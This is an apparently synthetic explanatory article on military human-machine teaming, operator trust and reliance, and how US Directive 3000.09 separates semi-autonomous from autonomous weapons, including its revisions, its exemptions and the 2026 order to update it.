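# Human-machine teaming in the military: trust, reliability and the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

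## What human-machine teaming means and why trust enters into it

Human-machine teaming divides a military task between people and machines that act partly on their own, so that each depends on the other. The machine may be a drone, a ground vehicle, a boat, or software that sorts images for an analyst. Armed forces want such teams because machines can go where it is too dangerous to send soldiers, and because sensors now collect far more data than people have time to look at. Teams that find and attack targets cause the most argument. People disagree about how far an operator should trust the machine, and about the point at which a weapon goes from helping with an attack to carrying it out by itself.

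A US Army AH-64E Apache helicopter crew directing an armed Gray Eagle drone is a simple example of human-machine teaming. The drone carries cameras, missiles and a laser for marking targets. A soldier at a ground station normally flies it, but the Apache pilot can ask to take over for a short time. *Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'* (Vergun, 2014) describes the process, based on the account of Lt. Col. Ed Vedder, whose battalion first demonstrated the pairing. The pilot plots a route and asks for control. Once the ground operator agrees, the drone flies the route and points its sensor at the map square the pilot has chosen, while the pilot goes back to flying the helicopter. The pilot can also launch the drone's missiles. Vedder's pilots were comfortable with this after eight hours in a simulator and four hours of live training, though they usually preferred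 to leave the drone to the ground operator.

Suppose the helicopter waits behind a mountain while the drone searches the valley beyond for a rocket launcher, a tactic that one pilot described at the same meeting. To carry out the attack, the team has to find a vehicle, identify it as a launcher and not a lorry, track it as it moves, select it as the target, strike it, and assess the damage. Armed forces often call this sequence the "kill chain", though they divide it into steps in different ways.

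A machine can take over some of the work at every step. The Gray Eagle searches along its route without anyone steering it. Software can do part of the identifying and tracking. The Atlantic Council, in *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), gives the example of Project Maven, a US programme whose software detects, tags and follows objects in imagery so that analysts know where to look first. In September 2021 the US Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, acknowledged that his service had used target-recognition software in a live kill chain for the first time. A guided missile steers itself once someone has launched it, and software can compare pictures from before and after the strike. Some defensive weapons already select targets themselves, shooting down incoming missiles that arrive too fast for a person to deal with one by one. Most of the legal and moral dispute concerns target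 selection, which determines whom or what the weapon will attack.

### From manned-unmanned teaming to human-machine teaming

The Apache and its drone are an example of manned-unmanned teaming, an older line of work that the Army first fielded in 2009, according to the U.S. Army's *Smart aircraft*. In 2013 the Army's aviation centre defined it as the coordinated use of soldiers, crewed and uncrewed vehicles, robots and sensors, in a passage quoted by the JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (European Security & Defence, 2019) lists five levels of control that a helicopter crew can have over a drone. At level 1 the crew receives the drone's information through the ground station, and at level 2 the crew receives it directly. At level 3 the crew controls the payload, which according to Vergun includes firing a missile. At level 4 the crew also flies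 the drone, and at level 5 it also handles take-off and recovery.

These levels don't specify how much the drone does by itself, so a crew at level 4 could be steering a machine with hardly any autonomy. In human-machine teaming, the machine must act partly on its own, but it need not be a vehicle. The Atlantic Council counts four elements in such a team: the people, the machines, the interactions between them, and the interface, meaning the displays and controls they use to interact. The best-known aircraft version is the "loyal wingman", in which one pilot directs a handful of fairly cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. By 2023 the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Australia, Turkey and India all had at least one such programme.

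*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes teaming from ordinary automation, which is much older, by a feedback loop in which the human and the machine each change what the other does. For example, operators send a drone into contested airspace under rules that limit what it does there. The drone classifies targets without help, and the operators change what they do next based on its classifications. Artillery has no such loop, because a crew can predict what the gun will do and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own for the crew to take into account.

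This test is useful, but systems meet it to different degrees. An aircraft's autopilot also produces behaviour that the pilot has to take into account, yet few pilots would call it a teammate. British doctrine draws the boundary by predictability. An automated system follows set rules, and anyone who knows them can predict its output. An autonomous system works from a broader statement of what its commander wants, and its individual actions may be unpredictable even when its overall activity is not. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, treats the two as ends of a continuum and observes that people tend to reclassify autonomous functions as mere automation once they get used to them. For trust, the label matters less than the fact that the operator cannot foresee all the machine's outputs and often has no time to check one before acting on it.

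Kaushal and colleagues distinguish teaming from full autonomy, in which people only design and start the system. They also expect teaming to be a step towards greater autonomy, since it lets armed forces test the machines and learn to use them. A government that invests in teaming may therefore not have chosen it as a lasting alternative to autonomous weapons.

### The third offset and the British concept note

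Human-machine teaming entered American defence policy through the "third offset strategy", which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced on 15 November 2014 (FitzGerald and Brimley, *The New DOD Offset Strategy*, 2014). His deputy, Robert Work, became its chief spokesman. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech given in Brussels in April 2016, Work explained that an offset is an advantage that makes up for an opponent's greater numbers. The United States had relied on battlefield nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s and on guided munitions from the 1970s. Work expected the third advantage to come from artificial intelligence and autonomy.

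But those technologies came mostly from commercial firms, and any rival could buy or copy them. Teaming was partly an answer to that problem. Freedberg (2015), a journalist who covered one of Work's speeches, presented it as a strategy built on the quality of American personnel, which China could not copy. Work used two terms for the idea. "Human-machine collaboration" meant computers that help people decide, and "combat teaming" meant new ways for crewed and uncrewed systems to fight together. *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (Military.com, 2016) lists both among the strategy's five parts, along with autonomous weapons linked by a network.

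In Brussels, Work promised that, in the American conception, people would always make the decisions on lethal force. He then made an exception for missile defence, where sixty missiles might arrive at once and no person could sort them out. The promise and the exception are compatible only if switching on the defensive system counts as the human decision. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends, and the speed of combat makes the question more pressing. Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon official, recalled in an interview with CSDS (2025) that the strategy's planners expected future fighting to move faster than people could decide.

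Britain's main statement of the idea is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018, JCN 1/18), a guide to designing future forces. Its argument begins with a chess story that Work had also told. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov. In 2005 a tournament admitted any mixture of people and computers, and two amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had strong machines. Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' better process for working with their computers. Enthusiasts borrowed the chess world's word for such a pairing, "centaur", and Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, noted the term "centaur warfighting".

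One tournament is weak evidence for a military doctrine. Chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. The ministry also mentioned that the program AlphaZero had since taught itself to play at the highest level in four hours, with no human partner. These objections weaken Kasparov's point about process less than they weaken any general claim that a person with a machine beats a machine alone.

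The ministry advised giving machines the tasks that people can reduce to clear rules and measures, and keeping people for judgements that depend on context. A soldier assaulting a building, for example, may have to tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun. The ministry warned against automating whatever is possible and leaving people the remainder, which it thought would produce cheap and fragile forces. Its advice covered only narrow AI, and it accepted that its assumptions would fail if machines came to match the human brain in every respect. The British Army (2022) later used the idea in the title of its plan for robotics, *Generating Human-Machine Teams*.

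### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons usually describe the person's role in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human is "in the loop" when the machine waits for a person's approval before it attacks. A human is "on the loop" when the machine attacks without waiting for approval but a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to what US policy calls semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what it calls operator-supervised weapons.

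An attack contains many loops, which makes it hard to say whether a human is in the loop. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) uses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, as an example. The missile chooses its own course to the target, so the human is out of the loop for steering. But the pilot decided to fire at that target, so the human is in the loop for the attack as a whole. Similarly, with the Gray Eagle, the Apache pilot is out of the loop while the drone follows its route and in the loop when a missile is launched.

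Phrases about the human's place in the loop also don't convey what is at stake. Scharre noted in Just Security in 2014 that a landmine and a toaster both work by a simple switch and both leave the human out of the loop once someone has set them. Scharre and Michael Horowitz, another American analyst, therefore treated the loop as only one of three dimensions of autonomy, as Mayer reports, alongside the machine's complexity and the task it performs.

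Some critics would abandon phrases such as "in the loop." Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute in *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* that people will always decide to use these systems, so placing a human in some loop just pushes the difficulties of autonomy aside. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea suited simpler, linear systems and now mainly gives comfort. These objections have merit, because a person with four seconds and one blurred picture counts as in the loop just as much as a person with ten minutes and three camera angles. But the phrases are still useful shorthand for who acts last before a weapon fires, as long as the speaker names the task.

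### Trust, reliance and reliability

Researchers distinguish between reliability, trust and reliance, which people confuse in everyday speech. Reliability is how often a machine does its job under stated conditions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the machine's advice or leaving a task to it.

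In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An Apache pilot may trust the drone completely but not use it because plotting a route would take too long. Another may distrust it but use it anyway because no other sensor can see past the mountain. So a commander who sees crews using a machine every day cannot conclude that they trust it.

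Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to each task and situation, not just to the machine as a whole. An operator might rightly trust a drone's software to spot vehicles but not to tell one type from another, or trust it in clear weather but not in fog.

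People base their trust in a machine on several kinds of evidence. Lee and See sort these into the machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. The UK Ministry of Defence adds familiarity, because people grow more confident in a machine the more often they see it work. Familiarity can mislead, since a run of good results in one place is weak evidence of how the machine will work in another.

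Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Both happen outside the military. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system failed. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

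A military example of misuse might involve a drone with software that labels vehicles for its operator. For six weeks in open desert, the software labels rocket launchers correctly, and the operator checks its labels less and less. The unit then moves to a farming valley at harvest time. The software labels a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes as a launcher, and the operator approves a strike without looking at the second camera, which clearly shows the pipes. The operator still trusted the software as much as before, although the change in surroundings had made it less reliable.

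Disuse often starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the danger occurs. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road each day and two of them are launchers. A detector flags both launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 998 vehicles, which is about 50. The crew receives 52 alerts a day, of which only two, or 1 in 26, are correct. After three days they switch the detector off, and on the fourth a launcher drives past unseen. The crew had good reason to doubt any single alert, but they should have kept the detector on because it had missed no launchers and had cut the number of vehicles they needed to examine each day from 1,000 to 52.

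A commander has to care about both too little trust and too much. Operators who distrust a machine will leave it unused, or will check and repeat its work, which uses up the time and attention the machine was supposed to save. Operators who trust it too much will let its errors through, and with weapons those errors include friendly fire and harm to civilians, as Konaev and Chahal of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2021. CSET's researchers had found the word "trust" in only 18 of 789 US military research items on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. A word count is a crude measure, and Konaev and Chahal acknowledged that developers were working on related qualities such as transparency and reliability. But they objected that this work concentrated on the machine and neglected the person who uses it.

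The need for trust grows with the number of machines each person handles. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that operators in British trials in 2016 could manage four or five systems at once as long as none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching video from four circling drones. But flying one drone through difficult terrain under threat took all of an operator's attention, and the other machines went unwatched, whether or not the operator intended it.

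## How the US directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons

US policy separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target. This test comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive defines several kinds of weapon and requires senior officials to approve some of them, but it bans none. It binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. It also excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed machines and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

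### The definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." To engage a target is to attack it, and an operator is a person who operates the weapon or the platform that carries it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence or advanced software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not the weapon's technical sophistication. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, is arguably autonomous by this test, according to Just Security. A new missile with far better software is not autonomous if a person picked its target.

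Some autonomous weapons, which the directive calls operator-supervised, let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive's glossary classes them as a kind of autonomous weapon because they can attack without further input once someone has switched them on, so supervision alone does not exempt a weapon from senior review. The Congressional Research Service and Just Security instead present them as a separate class between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

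A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. As long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, the weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and home in on them.

The distinction therefore depends on "target selection", which the directive defines as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement." Because of the words "for engagement", software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify a vehicle as a *potential* target, but a person has to identify it as a target to attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, made this difference plainer by calling selection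 "the determination" that a target is to be attacked. A determination is clearly a decision, whereas "identification" also commonly describes what recognition software does.

An operator can select a group of targets without selecting each member. The 2023 glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", does not count as a specific target group.

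### One missile, two missions

Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds nine enemy tanks driving along a road at 30 kilometres an hour, and a commander orders a missile strike on the column. The missile takes six minutes to get there. The tanks will move three kilometres in that time, so the crew aims the missile at the stretch of road where they should be when it arrives. There, the missile switches on its seeker, the sensor in its nose, and locks on to one of the tanks. No person has seen the seeker's picture or chosen that tank over the other eight.

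The missile is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the nine tanks as a group and the missile only picked one of them. The directive covers this case under "lock-on-after-launch" munitions, which count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the drone shows a second convoy a kilometre behind the tanks, for example, the crew may have to wait until the two groups separate.

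The next day the same crew launches an identical missile, with the same seeker and software, but orders it to search a district 20 kilometres across and attack any tank of the same model. Nobody knows where such tanks are, or whether the district contains any. The missile is now an autonomous weapon because the crew has specified only a type of target and left the missile to find an individual one.

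The distinction matters because on the first day someone had looked at nine particular vehicles and judged that attacking them there and then would serve a purpose. On the second day the missile would hit a tank that nobody had looked at, which could have been a wreck or had a crew that was trying to surrender.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called it a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. The right level may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

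The Congressional Research Service describes judgment in this sense as broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A ship's captain who expects a missile attack on the open sea might exercise enough judgment by deciding when to switch on the defensive guns and which part of the sky they should cover. The same level of judgment would be hard to defend for a weapon that searches a town.

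Some of the directive's other requirements make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what they have to do and what the weapon will do by itself. The people who use it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

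Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate, or who decides. Who decides is partly clear. For a weapon that goes through senior review, three named officials have to verify that its design allows enough judgment. For other weapons, the military service or agency that develops them decides. The appropriate level of judgment remains unclear. A Senate defence bill pending in June 2026 would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not define such judgment either, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted.

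Human Rights Watch also prefers the word "control" and criticised the 2023 text for deleting it in several places. American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word in UN talks, and a Pentagon official replied to the criticism by saying that it had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The deletions changed less than the criticism suggests. Several concerned loss of control "to unauthorized parties", meaning hackers and hijackers, and the new text still requires protection against interference by them. It also keeps "control" where the word matters most, in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose operator retains control over the decision to select targets.

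### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Officials have often described the directive as a guarantee that a person approves each attack. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." Marc Pelini, an Army colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, had similarly said in February 2021 that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said Pelini was "simply wrong".

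CSIS was right that the 2012 directive did not require a person to authorise every attack, and the 2023 version does not require it either. The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop". It defines weapons that attack without further human intervention, sets out how officials may approve them, and exempts some of them from that approval. These provisions would be unnecessary if a person had to authorise every attack. The Congressional Research Service also states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities when the Pentagon reissued the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

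The official's statement could be true in a weaker sense if "in the loop" includes the person who switches a weapon on, but that would leave open who picks the target. The official may also have meant to describe what American forces do, whatever the directive allows. Even then, the statement needs an exception for missile defence, as Work's promise in Brussels did. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems often have an automatic mode for mass attacks, and the operator of a Patriot in that mode is at most "on the loop".

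### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon needs two senior approvals unless an exemption applies. The first comes before formal development, when the Pentagon moves beyond early designs and commits to building the weapon. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. The second comes before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments need neither approval, as Horowitz explained in 2023.

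Before development, the three officials mostly examine plans and designs. They verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment and stay within limits of time and area, and that its design and intended use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. Before fielding, the requirements include results from tests under realistic conditions, trained operators and a completed legal review. A working group of officials from across the department supports them.

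The directive includes a flow chart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs this review. A weapon that the military intends to use only in a semi-autonomous way does not, and neither does one that an earlier approval already covers. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt:

- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks
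- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming

In all three cases the targets must be materiel, meaning equipment and not people. The table applies these rules to some simple cases.

| Use of the weapon | Kind of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile fired at a particular tank column | Semi-autonomous | No |
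| The same missile sent to find any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| A ship's guns that pick out and shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop them | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| A jammer that picks out enemy radars and disrupts them without damage | Autonomous | No |
| A gun that picks out people approaching a base while a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because the targets are people |

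An exempt weapon still goes through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing, testing and legal procedures. The department's purchasing guidance must also require a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt. But the service or agency developing the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, and the working group doesn't advise on whether a weapon needs review unless a service or agency asks. A service or agency could therefore classify a weapon as exempt too readily without being challenged.

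In cases of urgent military need, any official responsible for the approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver it issues, the Congressional Research Service reports.

It is unclear how often this procedure has been used. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no programme had met the conditions for review or some had received waivers. By 2023, Pentagon officials were repeatedly declining to discuss which weapons the review had covered (DefenseScoop, 2023). Congress may know more, because a fiscal year 2025 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous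 weapons.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 revisions "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and attributed their timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The definition of an autonomous weapon barely changed. The new version omits the word "human" before "operator", but this doesn't alter the meaning because the directive defines an operator as a person.

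Much of the new material made the review easier to carry out. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review for certain weapons without explaining how to start one. The 2023 text added the flow chart and the working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought this gave programme managers a green light, since they could now see which requirements they would have to meet. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had much the same reading but meant it as a criticism, calling the directive "not a policy of self-restraint."

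The 2023 version of the directive tightened the 2012 rules. The 2012 version limited a weapon's attacks only in time, and the 2023 version added limits on geography and other conditions. An approved weapon now needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer fits. The 2023 version also defines a specific target group for the first time. Without that definition, someone could have argued that "all tanks of this model in the district" was a group that an operator had selected.

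Other changes loosened the rules. The 2012 directive required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that it would not select and attack new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version dropped this explicit design requirement. If the military intends a weapon to select new targets after losing contact, the weapon still counts as autonomous under the directive's definitions and still needs approval.

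The exemptions for defensive weapons also grew. The original directive exempted supervised weapons that protected staffed bases or were aboard the crewed vehicles they protected. The new version also covers "networked" defence, in which the weapon can be away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense points out that the supervisor may then be far away, and that if the network fails, the weapon may still fire with nobody able to stop it. This could save a base whose communications an enemy has jammed, but it could also cause a fatal accident after a technical fault. The new version also adds an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

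Under the 2012 directive, the deputy secretary could waive the senior review but not the legal review that formed part of it. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate part of the directive, which the clause does not cover, requires the services to arrange legal reviews whenever they buy or modify autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

### Weak points in the definitions

The two main definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and attack targets without an operator, and semi-autonomous if the military *intends* it to attack only what an operator has selected. The missile in the example met both definitions on the first day, because it could hunt for any tank but had orders to strike one column. The review rules resolve the overlap by exempting a weapon as semi-autonomous if the military does not intend it to have any autonomous mode of operation.

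A weapon's classification depends on orders, training and operating procedures as well as engineering. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Just Security, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack, so they operate as semi-autonomous weapons. A change in procedure could make them autonomous weapons without any change to the aircraft.

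A test based on capability alone would classify every lock-on-after-launch missile as an autonomous weapon, since its seeker may lock on to any suitable target it finds. The directive also requires combatant commanders, who run American operations around the world, to use a weapon in keeping with the way the department tested and approved it. They may not use or modify a semi-autonomous weapon for autonomous attacks without specific approval, unless another exemption applies. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs review from the start unless it is exempt.

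These rules can work inside one armed force that trains its people and enforces its orders, but they would be harder for an outsider to check. An inspector who took the missile apart could learn what its seeker could recognise, but not whether the crew had picked a particular column or just a model of tank.

The directive also sets no minimum for how much an operator must know about a target or how long they must consider it before selecting it. If software marks 40 vehicles as hostile in an hour, and an operator must approve each one before a missile is launched at it, the operator has at most 90 seconds per vehicle. If the software marks 720, that falls to five seconds. An operator who sees a map symbol instead of video knows even less about each vehicle. In all these cases the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because a person selected every target. A commander might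 spend a day planning to send a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds something to strike, over one uninhabited valley for an hour to attack only radars of a certain type. That weapon is autonomous and needs two senior approvals, although a person may have thought far more about what it would hit.

Defenders of the directive can answer that it does regulate the hurried operator, because its requirement for appropriate judgment also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. Their displays must help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and the services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. An approval screen that allowed five seconds for a strike in a town would be hard to reconcile with these duties. But the duties set no minimum time, and the service that built the screen would also judge it, with no senior review to catch a mistake.

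Another think-tank paper, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the president's order of June 2026, proposes widening the definition. It argues that autonomy now also lies in software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, so this software should count as a weapon system along with the drone or missile. The status of such software is unclear under the present directive, which applies only to weapon systems. The proposal would bring the software in the 40-vehicle example closer to review. It would also need to specify which software counts, because much ordinary intelligence work feeds into the choice of targets.

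The term "specific target group" can become hard to apply during an attack. Just Security describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could have travelled 10 kilometres, so they might be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the swarm may search for them one by one.

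The directive offers some guidance but doesn't settle the case. The swarm has to stop or get more input if it can't complete the attack within the area and time that the commander intended. The rule for lock-on-after-launch missiles also suggests that the answer depends on which other targets the sensors might find. If the selected tanks are the only ones in an empty desert, any tank a drone finds there is almost certainly one of them. But if two other tank battalions are nearby, the drone may attack a vehicle that nobody selected, and the swarm is then in effect hunting for a type of target.

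The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles also has a loose boundary. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a great deal depends on the word "defending." He argued that a robot dog carrying supplies could have an automatic cannon for its own protection without senior approval, and that it could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them. The tanks would count as materiel, although they have people inside.

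The wording supports Kallenborn's concern. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers only weapons meant to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, which suggests incoming missiles or drones. The clause on uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. It does require an operator who can intervene, and the law of war still applies, so the robot dog could not lawfully fire on whatever it met. Even so, a weapon that none of the three senior officials had examined could select and attack a crewed tank.

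### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and called for yearly reviews afterwards to keep up with advances in AI. The order set off a political argument over whether the administration meant to loosen the rules.

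The memorandum does not set new definitions of autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable and that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results "and take corrective action as needed." An operator-supervised autonomous weapon could meet that definition while selecting its own targets, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve each attack.

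Just Security argued in July that the existing definitions should be tightened rather than replaced. It called on the Pentagon to specify how narrowly an operator must bound a target group, and to explain where AI agents that propose and carry out military plans would fit. Horowitz told NOTUS that officials had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about an update, because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should require by law that a human make the decision to use force.

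No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon was pressing ahead with drones. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for the armed forces' scattered drone efforts was due to begin operating by October 2027. The article did not mention a new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, but that does not guarantee that the public will see the change. The definitions of January 2023 are therefore the latest publicly known.

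## Whether a machine can be a trusted teammate or only a tool

Directive 3000.09 treats a machine as a weapon that somebody operates. Many American writers on human-machine teaming are more ambitious and want the machine to become a partner that soldiers trust. Critics answer that "teammate" is the wrong word for a device and may lead soldiers to expect more of the machine than it can deliver. The dispute is partly about language, but it also affects what engineers build and how closely operators watch the machines.

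### The case for a trusted partner

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an American plan to use intelligent machines both as tools and as "trusted partners to human operators". People contribute creative problem solving and an understanding of context, while machines contribute speed, precision and endurance. The armed forces also hope that pairing the two will limit the risks of machines acting unchecked. The pairing depends on trust, because soldiers who doubt a machine won't benefit from its speed.

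Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated that a supply convoy in which soldiers drive the lead truck and driverless trucks follow would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. But the soldiers in front need to know what the trucks behind them will do at an obstacle. Konaev and colleagues describe a design approach that would let soldiers ask the system "what if" questions and get answers in their own terms.

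The Pentagon wants future machines to adapt to their human teammates' state, anticipate their intentions, and apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a drone might hold back routine messages while the pilot it works with is dodging a missile.

Defence researchers have tested a small part of this idea with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied soldiers on foot. The mule displayed its goal (returning to base, for example), its priority (saving time) and the extra fuel it expected to use. Participants understood it best when it displayed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome. Adding information about uncertainty did not further increase their trust. So a machine can give people something like reasons, although the mule's designers chose which reasons it displayed, and the participants were not in combat.

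Konaev and colleagues conceded in 2021 that intelligent systems were "still largely tools and not true teammates", so their claim is about what machines could become. They also use "trust" in two ways. They define it as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks, and a soldier can have that confidence in a rifle. But they also ask how soldiers could come to trust AI partners as they now trust fellow soldiers. That is a much higher standard, because a soldier also trusts a comrade to come back for the wounded.

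### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's version of the loyal wingman is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone that flies with crewed fighters. The Air Force wants 1,000 of them, at roughly a third of the cost of a traditional fighter, according to Seck's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (2026). In June 2026 it ordered two models, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. The two firms are to build a total of at least 150 by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

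The pilot gives the drone tasks rather than steering it. *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes a test in which an F-22 pilot told a stand-in drone to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, patrol an area and carry out simulated attacks. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 in the same general way, acting as an airborne "quarterback" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

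Software on the drone works out how to carry out these orders. An FQ-44 prototype can taxi and take off by itself once an operator starts the process. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft too distant to see. The Apache pilots of 2014 plotted the Gray Eagle's route, whereas a CCA pilot leaves the route and some of the tactics to the software.

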